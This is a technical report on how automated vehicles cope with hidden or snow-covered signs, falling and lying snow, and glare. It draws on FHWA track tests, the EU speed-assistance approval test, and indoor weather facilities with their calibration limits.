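A vehicle that cannot detect a sign may still have it in its map. Similarly, in a survey about overgrown signs by the RAC, a British motoring organisation, 38% of drivers had relied on local knowledge of where a sign was when they couldn't see it. Another 18% had realised that a sign was hidden only when they reached a repeater, a smaller sign that restates the speed limit and can be up to 450 metres further on.

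Vehicles can also help to make such maps. In a road trial described in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) combined recognised signs, their positions and a written form of each rule into map entries. A fleet could use this method to record a sign in winter, when branches are bare, and supply it to other vehicles in summer.

The harder problem is what to do when the map shows a sign and the camera finds none. Suppose that one in every 1,000 mapped stop signs has gone since the last survey, and that the camera misses one in 100 of those still standing. Out of 100,000 mapped signs, 100 have gone and the camera misses 999 of the rest. When the camera finds nothing, then, the sign is still there about nine times in ten, and the vehicle should stop. Now suppose that so much has changed in an area that one sign in 50 has gone. The same calculation gives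 2,000 missing signs and 980 missed ones, so the map is wrong two times out of three. (These rates are invented, but the comparison between them is what a maker has to estimate.)

A vehicle's map is most likely to be wrong at roadworks, where workers put up temporary signs that no survey has recorded and cover permanent signs to cancel them. A vehicle that treats every covered sign as accidentally hidden, and uses the old limit from its map, would follow a rule that no longer applies. Choosing the lower of two limits is not always safe either, because slowing suddenly on a motorway can cause a rear-end crash.

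A vehicle can obey a mapped sign that its camera never detected, so engineers must record whether each sign on the track was in the map. Boyapati and colleagues, whose tests for the FHWA also included a prototype that relied on lidar and a detailed map, propose testing such vehicles twice, first on a road that matches the map and then on the same road after testers have changed it. The difference between the two runs would show how much the vehicle depends on the map.

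### How often recognition fails

The most direct evidence about production vehicles comes from a test on a closed campus road in Zagreb. 17 cars from 14 brands, most of them from 2020, drove past seven new signs in sunny weather. Four of the signs were speed limits and three prohibited overtaking. The cars passed them at 40 to 60 km/h, once for each of nine versions, while an observer noted what appeared on the dashboard.

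When the signs were uncovered, the cars displayed the correct sign in 87 of 119 cases. Many of the failures occurred because some models do not display overtaking signs. For speed limit signs alone, the cars displayed the correct one in 58 of 68 cases. When black paper covered half of each sign, in one of three orientations, they displayed the correct one in only 1 of 357 cases.

When a piece of black paper altered part of the symbol, for example making a 60 resemble an 80, the cars displayed a wrong sign in 32 of 119 cases. With half the sign covered, they almost always displayed nothing. A small patch of mud that alters the symbol may therefore be more dangerous than a large branch that hides it. A vehicle that detects no sign can fall back on its map or slow down, but a high-confidence misreading gives it no trigger to do either. Tests should count missed and misread signs separately.

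The black paper was a harsher cover than leaves because it hid an unbroken half of the sign, while leaves usually let some of it show through. The test also used driver assistance systems, whose makers may prefer to display nothing when a reading is uncertain, and newer software could do better. Even with these reservations, one success in 357 is low enough to conclude that cars of that generation could not handle half-covered signs.

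More recent research suggests that the right training data can fix much of this. For *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification*, Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues (2025) collected 5,746 photographs, taken by volunteers in city streets, of 26 types of sign, some clear and some partly hidden. A recognition model trained only on clear signs correctly identified 95% of clear signs but 64% of partly hidden ones. Its accuracy was particularly poor once more than 50 or 60% of a sign was covered. Two other models trained the same way correctly identified 56% and 52% of partly hidden signs.

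The team then tried an easier remedy, which was to train models on pictures of clear signs with squares, stripes and other shapes pasted over them. These models were between 55% and 82% accurate on real hidden signs. Training on photographs of real hidden signs raised accuracy on 12 types of sign to 96% for the team's own model and 99% for the best existing one. The difference between pasted and real covers matters for track tests too, because a cardboard rectangle may not affect a system in the same way as ivy.

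The 99% result does not apply directly to a moving car. The photographers stood still and pointed a camera at the sign, and their largest images were about 3,500 by 4,600 pixels. The car in the example above has 23 pixels to work with. The models also had to choose among only 12 types. If pictures of the same physical sign appeared in both the training and the test data, the task would have been easier still.

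Snow-covered signs have had less attention. *Recognition of Russian traffic signs in winter conditions* (Pavlov, Davletshin and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition to detect signs in real winter footage from Russia, filmed at various speeds and in varying weather and light. The footage includes snow as it actually lies on signs, but nobody controlled how much of each sign was covered, so it cannot show how much snow makes detection start to fail. A track test could, because testers can control the coverage. The FHWA's programme did not do this in its three phases of testing, which concentrated on the road surface and its markings. Boyapati and colleagues list sign recognition in bad weather, including stop signs and variable speed limits, as a subject for future research.

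People also alter signs deliberately to deceive software, which is a matter of security and needs tests of its own.

### The European speed-limit test

The European Union requires a test of sign recognition for intelligent speed assistance, which shows the driver the current limit and warns or slows the car when it goes faster. These systems became compulsory on new cars in July 2024, according to *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the test, which has one part that can take place on a track and another that takes place on public roads.

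For the first part, the organisation that runs the approval tests chooses at least three different numerical speed-limit signs, including an electronic one, and sets them up on a track or a public road. The car's map must not contain their positions when the test starts, because the test checks whether the car recognises temporary signs, such as those at roadworks. The car drives past each sign faster than the limit shown, and must display the correct limit for every sign no later than two seconds after passing it.

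In two seconds at 20 metres per second, a car travels 40 metres beyond the sign, which is reasonable for a speed limit but would be useless for a stop sign. When Yan, Zhang and colleagues tested a passenger car with the procedure in China, it met the requirements but recognised the signs later at higher speeds. The regulation also accepts a laboratory test that gives equivalent results. *Vehicle in the Loop Testing of Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* (2024) describes running production cars on rollers in front of a video of simulated signs, but presents this as an aid to development, not a replacement for the final road test.

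The public-road part is a 400-kilometre drive on urban roads, rural roads and motorways, with at least 15% of the distance in darkness. This time the car may use its map. The score is the share of the distance over which the car had the right limit:

TP_D = (d_correct / d_total) × 100%

It must reach 90% overall and 80% on each of the three types of road.

Hidden signs do not count in either part. The requirements apply only to signs that are undamaged and "not partially or fully covered", for example by foliage, snow or dirt. The regulation also excludes faded and bent signs. The car must have a clear view of the sign for at least one second, and there must be no blinding sunlight and no fog, heavy rain or snow that affects visibility. A maker and the test organisation can agree to use harder conditions in the first part, but they do not have to.

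These limits make sense for a driver's aid. The maker cannot keep hedges from hiding signs, and a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021) encourages member states to place their signs correctly. According to the regulation's eighth recital, speed assistance need not be as capable as a self-driving car, because it only assists a driver. An ADS has no driver who might remember the speed limit or notice the sign behind the hedge, so a pass in this test is weak evidence that an ADS can manage without a driver.

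The distance score also hides many missed signs. Thatcham Research, a British centre that tests cars for insurers, drove three cars for about 4,500 miles and scored them in two ways. It calculated the share of the distance with the right limit on display, and the share of limit changes after which the car displayed the new limit correctly. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results:

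| Car | Right by distance | Right at limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

The MG was wrong over 8.7% of the distance, so it would pass the EU's 90% threshold, but it was wrong at 25.7% of the limit changes. This is possible because a mistake often lasts only until the next sign. If the MG's errors all began at a limit change, they lasted on average about a third of the way to the next change. A hidden sign followed by a visible repeater would hardly affect the distance score. A stop sign has no repeater, so only a score that counts each sign can indicate how a vehicle would cope with a hidden one. According to Auto Express, the Tesla had more trouble with LED signs and in the countryside, where its map data was poorer.

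Other test organisations are beginning to score both. A draft protocol from Euro NCAP (2024) awards points for more than 80% by distance and more than 80% by event, and the MG would miss the event threshold. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that Euro NCAP's new road checks cover about 1,200 miles per vehicle in at least three countries. In the United States, *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), a draft from the insurer-funded IIHS, uses a closed track so that nobody has to break the speed limit on a public road.

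A drive of 1,200 miles will probably pass some overgrown or dirty signs. But a single percentage doesn't show whether errors came from those signs, from clean signs that the car misread, or from out-of-date map entries. To find out how much of a sign a vehicle needs to see, testers would have to leave the sign off the map, cover it in steps, and record how far away the vehicle detects it each time.

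## What do falling and lying snow do, and how have vehicles fared on snowy tracks?

Falling snow hides distant objects and makes sensors detect objects that aren't there. Snow on a sensor's cover can block its view. Snow on the ground buries lane markings and kerbs, and changes the shapes that a vehicle compares with its map. Each problem needs its own test, because a heater that clears a camera cannot uncover a lane line. The FHWA tested vehicles on a track in Ohio in 2018, 2019 and early 2021. The first two rounds together covered rain, low sun, blocked sensors, and snow in the air and on the road. The third concentrated on snow and ice on the road. In 2021, a car that relied on cameras failed on snowy roads that a prototype with lidar and a map usually handled.

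### Snow in the air

Falling snow scatters light away from the path between an object and the camera, and scatters daylight into it. The object's contrast drops with distance d as

C = C₀ e^(−σd)

where C₀ is the contrast close up and σ grows with the density of the snow. Visibility is the distance at which contrast has dropped to 5%, so σ is about 3 divided by the visibility. In heavy snow, with a visibility of 400 metres, an object 60 metres away keeps 64% of its contrast, and one 200 metres away keeps 22%.

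Flakes near the lens can be more of a nuisance, because they cross the image as large blurs and shine in the headlamps at night. But a flake has usually moved on by the next frame, so a system that tracks objects over several frames can ignore much of the interference.

Lidar loses more, because its light has to cross the snow twice. The echo from a large surface at distance R is proportional to e^(−2σR)/R². If a lidar can just detect such a surface at 200 metres in clear air, the formula gives it a range of about 97 metres in the same heavy snow. This estimate is rough because it treats the snow as an even haze.

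Single flakes also return echoes. Suppose a flake 4 millimetres wide is 5 metres away in a beam 20 millimetres wide, so it catches 4% of the light. If the flake reflects 80% of what it catches, and a dark car 50 metres ahead reflects 10%, the flake's echo is about 0.04 × 8 × 10² = 32 times as strong as the car's. A lidar that keeps only the strongest echo would record the flake instead of the car. One that records several echoes per pulse can detect both, because most of the beam passes the flake.

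Software can remove many of the false points by deleting those with no close neighbours, because a flake usually produces an isolated point while a solid surface produces a cluster. But the beams spread apart with distance. If they are 0.2° apart, neighbouring points on a wall are 35 millimetres apart at 10 metres but 350 millimetres apart at 100 metres, so a filter that deletes every point with no neighbour within 100 millimetres would delete the distant wall. Better filters search a wider area around more distant points. Even then, if the rows of beams are 0.4° apart, a pedestrian at 100 metres produces only about three points, and a strict filter could remove them along with the snow. A track test of a filter should therefore count missed pedestrians as well as false obstacles.

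Falling snow interferes with radar much less than with lidar. At 77 gigahertz, radar waves are 3.9 millimetres long, thousands of times longer than a lidar's, and dry flakes scatter little of their energy. In an earlier FHWA report also called *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather*, Neumeister and Pape (2019) note that radar gets through precipitation better than lidar.

That report covers tests of five production cars with driver assistance, three in March 2018 and two, Vehicles D and E, in January 2019. In one of the 2019 tests, a snow gun blew a narrow cloud of snow across the lane while D and E followed another car at 20 and 30 mph, and neither lost track of it. At 30 mph, D came within 39 feet of the car ahead on average, compared with 61 feet without the gun, while E stayed 22 feet further back than without the gun. The snow probably did not cause these changes, because they began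 before the cars reached the cloud, and when natural snow fell during some of D's 20 mph runs, its following distance changed by less than a foot. The test is also limited as evidence about a real snowstorm, where snow fills the whole space between the two cars.

Simulated rain produced a clearer example of a false obstacle. One of the 2018 cars braked hard in every run as it approached the sprinklers, as if it had detected a stopped object.

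### Snow on the sensors

Snowflakes fall at about one metre per second, so at 20 metres per second (45 mph) a forward-facing sensor cover is hit by about 20 times as much snow per square centimetre as lands on the road. If the snow landing on the road would melt to two millimetres of water an hour, the snow hitting the cover would melt to 40. If one flake in ten sticks, half an hour of driving leaves two centimetres of light snow on the cover. Short test runs will miss this build-up. The longest stretch in the FHWA's 2021 lane tests was about 1,500 feet, which takes just over a minute at 15 mph.

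Snow stuck to a sensor affects cameras, lidar and radar differently. A camera has a small lens, so a lump of snow on it can hide most of the view. On a spinning lidar with a window ten centimetres across, a patch three centimetres wide covers about 34° of the surroundings, and the lidar may work normally everywhere else. Wet snow weakens a radar signal much more than dry snow does, because liquid water absorbs the signal strongly. Dry snow and ice absorb very little, though a layer of ice can still reflect or bend the signal.

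Makers fit heaters, wipers, air jets and washers to keep sensors clear. Melting all the snow that hits a window of 100 square centimetres in the example above would take about 37 watts, plus the heat lost to the wind. Thirty such windows would need more than a kilowatt. Heating can also turn dry snow into slush, and Neumeister and Pape report that modest amounts of slush on parts of a heated radar affected adaptive cruise control. The 2018 team managed only one run in natural falling snow. Cruise control would not activate during that run, and the car displayed "Reduced Radar Visibility".

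For a harsher test, the team sprayed the sensors of the three 2018 cars with water and left them overnight in a cold chamber, where about a quarter of an inch of ice formed. None of the systems would engage. The testers then scraped the ice away in layers and tried again. With a clean camera and a thin layer of ice on its radar, one car could follow another in slow traffic, but it came within about 9 feet of the car ahead in the two runs it completed, compared with an average of 17 feet with clean sensors. A second car defrosted its own radar but still had a thin sheet of ice in front of its camera. It came within about 4 feet of the car ahead, compared with 14 feet with clean sensors.

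Packed snow had a similar effect on Vehicle E in 2019. With a moderate amount on its camera and radar, lane centring would not engage, but the vehicle could still follow another car. With more snow, it could usually still do this, but once it lurched towards the car ahead and the driver had to intervene.

In these tests, a thin layer of ice on the sensors was more dangerous than a thick one. Thick ice shut the system down, but a car with partly blocked sensors could keep driving with a much smaller safety margin. Testing only clean and fully covered sensors would miss this worst case, so engineers need to build up the ice in steps.

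Tests with salt brine, which road crews spread and traffic sprays onto cars, were inconclusive. With brine on its sensors, Vehicle D followed about 10 feet closer at 20 mph, while Vehicle E's following distance hardly changed. But D had also followed more closely in the snow-gun runs, for reasons nobody identified, so the brine may not have caused the change.

### Snow on the road

A camera usually detects a lane by the bright paint on darker asphalt. Snow hides the paint and adds other bright edges, such as the side of a tyre rut or the line left by a plough. These edges may follow the lane for a while and then leave it.

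Lidar can measure the height of a kerb and can often detect painted markings, because paint reflects more laser light than asphalt does. Snow hides both. An ordinary kerb is about six inches high, and the snow on the FHWA's track in 2021 was three to six inches deep. Radar cannot help find the markings because it does not detect paint even on a bare road.

A vehicle with a detailed map can drive without lane markings if it knows its own position. To find that position, the software shifts and turns the latest lidar scan until it best fits the map. A common method minimises the sum of the squared distances between matching points. Suppose walls line both sides of a street and a plough has left a bank of snow half a metre thick against the right-hand wall. The left side of the scan fits the map with no shift, but the right side fits best when shifted sideways by half a metre. If each side has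 the same number of points, the software chooses the shift of t metres that minimises t² + (t − 0.5)², which gives t = 0.25. The vehicle's estimate of its position is then 25 centimetres out, although the lidar measured every distance correctly.

Tall objects reduce the problem, since snow rarely buries a tree or a lamp post. On an open road with few tall objects, the software has fewer visible objects to rely on.

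Neumeister and Pape point out that in deep snow, human drivers often leave the marked lanes and follow one another's tracks. A vehicle that keeps precisely to the mapped lane could then end up between two lines of traffic.

### Vehicles D and E on covered lane lines

In the 2019 test of lane centring, the driver let the car drift gently to the left at 45 mph and released the steering wheel. The team repeated this with patches of natural snow on the lane markings, and with snow spread over both markings until they were invisible.

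| Lane markings | D detected the lines | D stayed in lane | E detected the lines | E stayed in lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Patchy snow | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Covered | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

Snow cannot explain D's failures on the covered markings, because D also left the lane in every run on bare ones. D even detected the lines more often when snow covered them. Neumeister and Pape suggest that the paint contrasted poorly with the road, while the edge of the snow stood out. The testers had laid the snow neatly along both lines, which drivers rarely encounter, so the test was probably easier than an ordinary snowy road.

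The report concludes that the cars performed better with full snow cover than with patchy snow. That fits how often D detected the lines, but both cars stayed in the lane more often in patchy snow. The 2018 round somewhat supports the idea that small amounts of snow matter, since a little snow blown over one line stopped one car from tracking it.

Both rounds also included runs on a curve towards a setting sun less than 15° high, which makes them an exception among track tests of glare. Two of the 2018 cars lost the lane on this curve even without glare, so their runs could not show whether glare had an effect. The third stayed centred in all three of its glare runs. In 2019, car E stayed in its lane in every run, with or without glare. Car D left the lane in six of seven runs with glare and six of seven without, but it prompted the driver to take over in two of the glare runs, both times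 near the point of greatest glare. These results suggest that a low sun had little effect on how these cars followed lane markings. The team did not test whether the cars could detect a pedestrian or a traffic light in front of the sun.

### The winter test of 2021

The FHWA returned to the Ohio site between 28 January and 3 March 2021 with two new vehicles. The first was a production car with driver assistance, eight cameras, a forward radar and twelve ultrasonic sensors. The second was a Level 3 prototype with lidar, two cameras and three radars. According to Boyapati and colleagues, the prototype used aftermarket sensors and open-source software. It found its position by matching lidar data to a detailed map and followed a path that engineers had programmed.

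The team used natural snow. They drove a car along the track to make tyre ruts, or cleared a strip with one pass of a snowplough, leaving the lane markings on either side buried. Each vehicle drove seven times in each condition. Boyapati and colleagues treated a deviation of more than 2.8 feet from the intended path as critical, which is about where a six-foot-wide car reaches the line in a 12-foot lane. The table gives the number of successful runs out of seven. At the junction, the camera car drove straight on and the prototype turned left.

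| Task | Road | Camera car | Prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | Dry | 7 | 7 |
| | Tyre ruts | 0 (steering never engaged) | 6 |
| | Ploughed strip | 7 | 7 |
| | Ice | 7 | 7 |
| Change lane | Dry | 7 | 7 |
| | Ruts throughout | 0 (steering never engaged) | 6 |
| | Clear road into ruts | 0 (strayed) | 7 |
| Cross a junction | Dry | 7 | 7 |
| | Clear road into ruts | 0 (strayed) | 7 |
| | Clear road into patchy slush | 0 (strayed) | 6 |
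| | Ruts throughout | 0 (steering never engaged) | 6 |

In the six conditions with ruts or slush, the camera car succeeded in none of its 42 runs, while the prototype succeeded in 38 of its 42. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but seven runs per condition are too few to establish a precise failure rate.

Snow still covered the lane markings on the ploughed strip, so the camera car may have earned its perfect score there by following the edges of the strip, which happened to lie inside the lane. If the plough had strayed across the lane line, the car might well have crossed it too. The car's behaviour elsewhere fits this explanation. On the icy road, it drifted at the same place in every run, where the ploughing pattern changed. When it tried to change lanes into ruts, it ended up straddling the boundary between ploughed and unploughed snow.

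At the junction with ruts beyond it, the camera car slowed suddenly from 25 mph to 9 mph, steered around a ridge of snow into the next lane, and sped up again. The testers thought avoiding the ridge was sensible, because the car sat low and the snow was high, but that drifting into another lane could be dangerous. A human driver might have stopped, since there was no clear path ahead.

All four of the prototype's failures were in localisation. In the failed lane-keeping run, it calculated that it was more than 80 feet from its path when it was about 5 feet away. Much the same happened during a left turn through slush. The software probably found an entirely wrong match between scan and map, since a snowbank that shifts the match by a few inches would not explain an 80-foot error. The team did not establish the cause. A sudden jump of 80 feet should be easy to detect because it is inconsistent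 with the wheel-sensor readings; at 15 mph a car moves 22 feet in a second. The actual deviation would have put the side of the car about two feet into the next lane.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Equip Automated Vehicles with Redundant Driving Automation System Components for Enhanced Safety* (2024) uses the test to recommend considering lidar-based perception over cameras in winter. The test is good evidence that a lidar and a map can keep a vehicle in a snow-covered lane, but not that lidar is better at detecting pedestrians in a snowstorm. The two vehicles differed in their maps, software and path planning as well as in their sensors. The prototype did not have to detect the lane, and it took no part in the test with a stopped car because it could not detect one. None of the planned conditions included falling snow, so the prototype's lidar was not tested against false points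 from snowflakes.

The camera car did take the stopped-car test, approaching a soft dummy car at 25 mph. It stopped safely in all seven runs on a dry road and all seven on ice. Its average stopping time rose from 11.7 seconds on the dry road (range 11.4 to 11.8) to 15.6 seconds on ice (range 10.8 to 19.0). Boyapati and colleagues attribute the increase to deliberately gentler braking, but the tyres were skidding and the anti-lock brakes had engaged, so the car may have had less grip.

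The results may make both vehicles look better than they are, because there was no other traffic and the team drove more slowly in the snow than on the dry road for safety.

### Is it a failure if the steering never engages?

In 21 of the camera car's 42 unsuccessful runs, snow covered the road from the start and the steering never engaged. In the other 21, the car started on a clear road with its steering engaged, drove into the snow and strayed from its path. The success column shows zero for both types of failure, but on a public road the first would leave the driver steering as usual, while the second could cause a crash.

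Not engaging is the right response if a system's operational design domain (ODD) excludes snow-covered roads. The testers expected the car to hand back control when it detected conditions outside its ODD. If a licensing test scored not engaging the same as leaving the lane, makers would have a reason to let their systems engage when they should not. But the prototype got through similar ruts in most of its runs, so the road was drivable. A maker that includes such roads in its ODD should not get credit for a vehicle that will not drive on them.

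The 21 runs in which the steering never engaged are still weak evidence that the car could detect degradation. Boyapati and colleagues conclude that the steering needed a clear lane marking to switch on, but the runs from clear road into snow suggest that it had no equally strict condition for switching off. Only a test that begins in good conditions and moves into bad ones can expose this weakness.

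An automated driving system (ADS) with no human ready to take over would have to slow down or stop if it met such snow mid-trip. Neumeister and Pape warn that this may not be satisfactory if other vehicles are moving at speed. They also found that the owner's manuals of the cars they tested mentioned limits in bad weather but gave no way to tell whether particular conditions were within those limits. Drivers who cannot judge this depend on the vehicle to detect when conditions are outside its limits.

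### Winter testing since 2021

These scores come from older vehicles. Four of the five production cars were 2018 models, the other was from 2016, and even the prototype is more than five years old. Snow still scatters laser light and covers lane lines, but newer sensors and software could produce very different results on the same track.

Developers have since tested more automated vehicles in real winters. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Test Conquers Extreme Weather Conditions* (2022) describes a pilot in Finland in which Sensible 4's self-driving Toyotas covered nearly 3,728 miles in 560 hours, sometimes with heavy snow over the road markings. The company reported that the vehicles performed well and that it had learned how freezing rain affects the hardware and how the vehicles adapt to the tracks ploughs leave. These figures give an average speed of less than 7 mph, at which a vehicle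 has far more time to react than it would at main-road speeds.

In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo wrote that its vehicles already handled rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it was working on snowier weather. The difference between cold and snow matters for licensing, because working at −10°C on a dry road does not show that a vehicle can cope with snow. MOIA's *Winter test for autonomous driving* describes trials of Volkswagen's self-driving ID. Buzz in Oslo that test how its sensors perform in snow and how it deals with snow-covered signs and markings.

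According to CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow*, a four-year European project with a budget of €9.7 million presented its work on perception and localisation in bad weather in August 2026, at a sensor test centre in Germany.

Some test protocols still exclude snow. ASEAN NCAP's *IVASA Test Protocol for Intelligent Driving*, from Southeast Asia's car safety programme, allows public-road tests only in favourable weather. Excluding snow matters little in Southeast Asia, but the rule also excludes heavy rain.

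## How are these conditions staged, and how close do they come to nature?

Instead of waiting for bad weather, engineers can produce it around the vehicle or apply its effects directly to the sensors, as the FHWA's team did when they iced three cars in a cold chamber. Both methods match nature only in some respects. Researchers have checked this most carefully for rain, and found that the amount that falls often differs from the amount set by about a fifth or more. A lamp can match the brightness of a low sun but not its distance. Snow machines tend to make frozen droplets instead of flakes, and few published studies compare the two.

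### Halls, tunnels and sprinklers

Jtown, a test site of the Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI), has a three-lane hall 200 metres long. Staff can dim its lights in 50-metre sections, and it has equipment to produce rain, fog and backlight, according to JARI's *Specific Environment Area*. CARISSMA, a research centre at a technical university in Ingolstadt, Germany, has an indoor hall and an outdoor track with 20 sprinklers. In France, the public agency Cerema runs PAVIN, a much smaller chamber for fog and rain.

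The figures below for Jtown come from *LIBRE* (Carballo, Lambert and colleagues, 2020), and those for CARISSMA's hall come from *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection with Automotive Radar* (Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues, 2024). The rest come from *Test Sites* and *REHEARSE-3D* (Raisuddin, Holmblad and colleagues, 2025).

| Facility | Space | Rain settings, mm per hour | Visibility in the thickest fog |
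|---|---|---|---|
| Jtown hall | 200 m long, with rain over half of it | 30 to 80 | 10 m |
| CARISSMA hall | 50 m by 4 m under the rain | 16 to 98 | 6 m |
| CARISSMA track | 210 m long, with rain over 112 m at most | 10 to 50 | – |
| PAVIN | 30 m by 5.5 m, and 2.2 m high | 10 to 180 | 10 m |

Most of these settings are extreme. The German weather service counts 15 to 25 mm per hour as heavy rain, according to *Center for Mobility and Sensor Testing Roding* (Engstle and Turrado Blanco, 2022). The paper describes a rain, fog and light hall in Germany that belongs to the Austrian engineering company AVL. Newer sites add artificial sunlight. The Taiwan Transportation Equipment Guide (2026) reports that a new proving ground in Taiwan has automated controls for rain, fog, sun glare and backlight. Korea's K-City also offers configurable test conditions, but the published calibrations come from Germany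 and France. Descriptions of all these sites mention rain or fog far more than snow.

Indoor halls can reproduce fog well. In *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), Li, Duthon and colleagues describe how PAVIN's nozzles spray water at high pressure to make droplets about as small as those in natural fog. The team filled the chamber until visibility fell to 10 metres, then let the droplets evaporate. Visibility rose past 300 metres in about ten minutes, while an instrument recorded it every second. A single run therefore covers every density in between, and engineers can find the visibility at which a lidar first detects a dummy. However, Weihmayr and colleagues found that the fog in CARISSMA's hall was not perfectly steady, with visibility varying between 17 and 23 metres at a setting of 20.

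The main weakness of a hall is its short length, which limits how fast cars can drive. Engstle and Turrado Blanco report a top speed of less than 30 km/h in theirs, and Carballo and colleagues drove at 15 to 25 km/h at Jtown for safety. At these speeds, much less rain hits the sensors than on a main road. If raindrops fall at 6 metres per second, a vertical sensor cover on a car moving at 72 km/h collects 3.3 times as much water per square centimetre as the road does, compared with 1.4 times at 30 km/h.

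A climatic wind tunnel avoids this by moving the air instead of the car. *An Investigation of ADAS Camera Performance Degradation* describes a rain system in a tunnel at Ontario Tech University that recreates the rain, including its drop sizes, that a vehicle meets at different driving speeds. This is a good way to study how water or snow builds up on a lens and whether a wiper clears it. But the car stands still, so it cannot approach a pedestrian or a sign from 100 metres away. *Drive-Thru Climate Tunnel* proposes a tunnel that cars would drive through, partly because outdoor tests are hard to repeat.

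Some test programmes avoid staging these conditions. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues report in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* that the 2026 crash-avoidance protocol checks whether a car's systems still work in rain, fog, ice, dirt and sun glare, but that carmakers often submit data from public roads instead of running a track test.

### Artificial suns

The sun is so far away that its rays are nearly parallel, so its angle above the horizon and its brightness stay the same while a car drives 100 metres towards it. With a lamp used in its place, both change. A lamp five metres above the camera appears 7° above the horizontal from 40 metres away and 14° from 20 metres. Two cameras 1.5 metres apart on the same car would see the sun in the same direction, but from 40 metres they would see the lamp in directions that differ by 2°.

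Brightness is easier to match. Carballo and colleagues set up a six-kilowatt xenon lamp at Jtown with an intensity of up to 350 million candelas. The light reaching a surface is the intensity divided by the square of the distance, so the lamp can deliver

350,000,000 / 40² ≈ 219,000 lux

at 40 metres, which fits the 200,000 lux that the team set as the maximum at the car. They drove ten models of lidar through the beam, one at a time. Near the brightest point, the lidars recorded almost nothing of the targets, the road or the wall ahead. These reappeared once the car was in much weaker light.

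The result has little relevance to sunsets, because no low sun is that strong. A surface facing the midday sun receives roughly 100,000 lux, and one facing a sun 10° above the horizon receives about 40,000. Carballo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't expect such strong light at the horizon, and see the risk mainly for steeply tilted lidars. The same lamp could have delivered 35,000 lux from 100 metres away, which is much closer to the light of a low sun.

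Lux is also the wrong unit for a lidar, since it weights light by how bright it looks to the human eye. All ten lidars used wavelengths between 850 and 905 nanometres, which people cannot see. Xenon lamps emit strongly at several wavelengths in and around that band, so a xenon lamp could blind a lidar that would work in sunlight of the same lux. The team would have had to measure the light at each lidar's wavelength to know whether this happened.

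The lighting of the rest of the scene also affects a camera. Jtown's general lighting reaches 1,600 lux, and Engstle and Turrado Blanco specify 2,000 lux for AVL's hall, a figure they take from Euro NCAP's daytime tests. Outdoors, with the sun at 10°, the side of a pedestrian that faces the car still receives several thousand lux from the sky. That side would be darker in the hall, so a lamp as bright as the real sun would produce a harsher contrast than occurs in nature. A pass under these conditions would be reassuring, but a failure might be due to the unnatural contrast.

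MHI's *Artificial Climatic Experiment Facilities* describes a brighter chamber, with 15,000 to 50,000 lux, but none of its sides is longer than 13 metres.

AVL has built another kind of artificial sun, which acts on the sensor more than on the scene. According to AVL, a robot arm moves a lamp across a hemisphere around the vehicle's camera in steps as small as 0.01°, a distance the real sun covers in about 2.4 seconds. This precision helps because the bright ghosts in a camera image shift with the angle of the light. Engineers can find the exact angle at which a ghost lands on a traffic light and return to it after each software update, whereas a natural sunset passes through that angle only once.

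A lamp close to the camera lights the lens but not much else. It cannot turn a pedestrian into a silhouette, cast long shadows across the lane markings or make a wet road shine. A camera might therefore do well under AVL's lamp and still fail on a wet road at sunset.

Engineers also stage glare in simulators and with scale models. *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025), a study of automated reversing at a loading dock, tests a fixed camera that checks the area behind a truck for people. The sun is at 6° in the simulator, while the lamp that stands in for it in the scale-model set-up is at 9°. If the camera did better in one than the other, the difference in angle could explain it as well as the staging could. The lamp would be a better check on the simulator if both used the same angle.

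### Machine-made snow and covered signs

A snow gun sprays water and compressed air into a cold space, where the droplets freeze. Natural snow crystals grow from water vapour, which gives them branches and gaps. In *Caractérisation of snow produced in a climatic wind tunnel*, Boisson-Kouznetzoff and Palier compared the two at the Jules Verne climatic wind tunnel. Based on the density of the snow cover and the size and shape of its grains, they found the artificial snow equivalent to natural snow that had aged or drifted in the wind. It may therefore substitute fairly well for old snow on a road or snow blowing across it, but poorly for a fresh snowfall.

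Aircraft engineers face the same problem, because they need snow to test engines and wings. *Experimental Simulation of Natural-Like Snow Conditions in the Rail Tec Arsenal (RTA)* (2023) concludes that existing facilities do not reproduce natural snow well enough, especially the size and shape of its particles. It presents a new technique from the European research project ICE GENESIS that is intended to come closer.

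Particle shape can greatly affect a lidar test. Suppose that a natural snowflake is 4 millimetres wide, weighs half a milligram and falls at one metre per second. A frozen droplet from a snow gun, half a millimetre wide, weighs about 0.06 milligrams and falls at nearly two metres per second. Per milligram of ice, the flake blocks almost eight times as much light, if its gaps are ignored. The droplets also fall nearly twice as fast, so at the same snowfall rate only about half as much ice is in the air. Artificial snow falling at the same hourly rate as real snow could therefore block only about a fifteenth as much of the laser's light.

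The error can also go the other way, because frozen droplets a tenth of a millimetre wide fall so slowly that they would block two or three times as much light as the flakes at the same snowfall rate. These figures are rough, but they show that snowfall rate alone isn't enough to describe the snow in a lidar test.

Even the snowfall rate can be ambiguous. MHI's chamber produces 190 to 250 millimetres of snow a day. If this is the depth of fresh snow, it is about one centimetre an hour, an ordinary snowfall. If it is the depth of water after the snow melts, the snowfall is roughly ten times as heavy.

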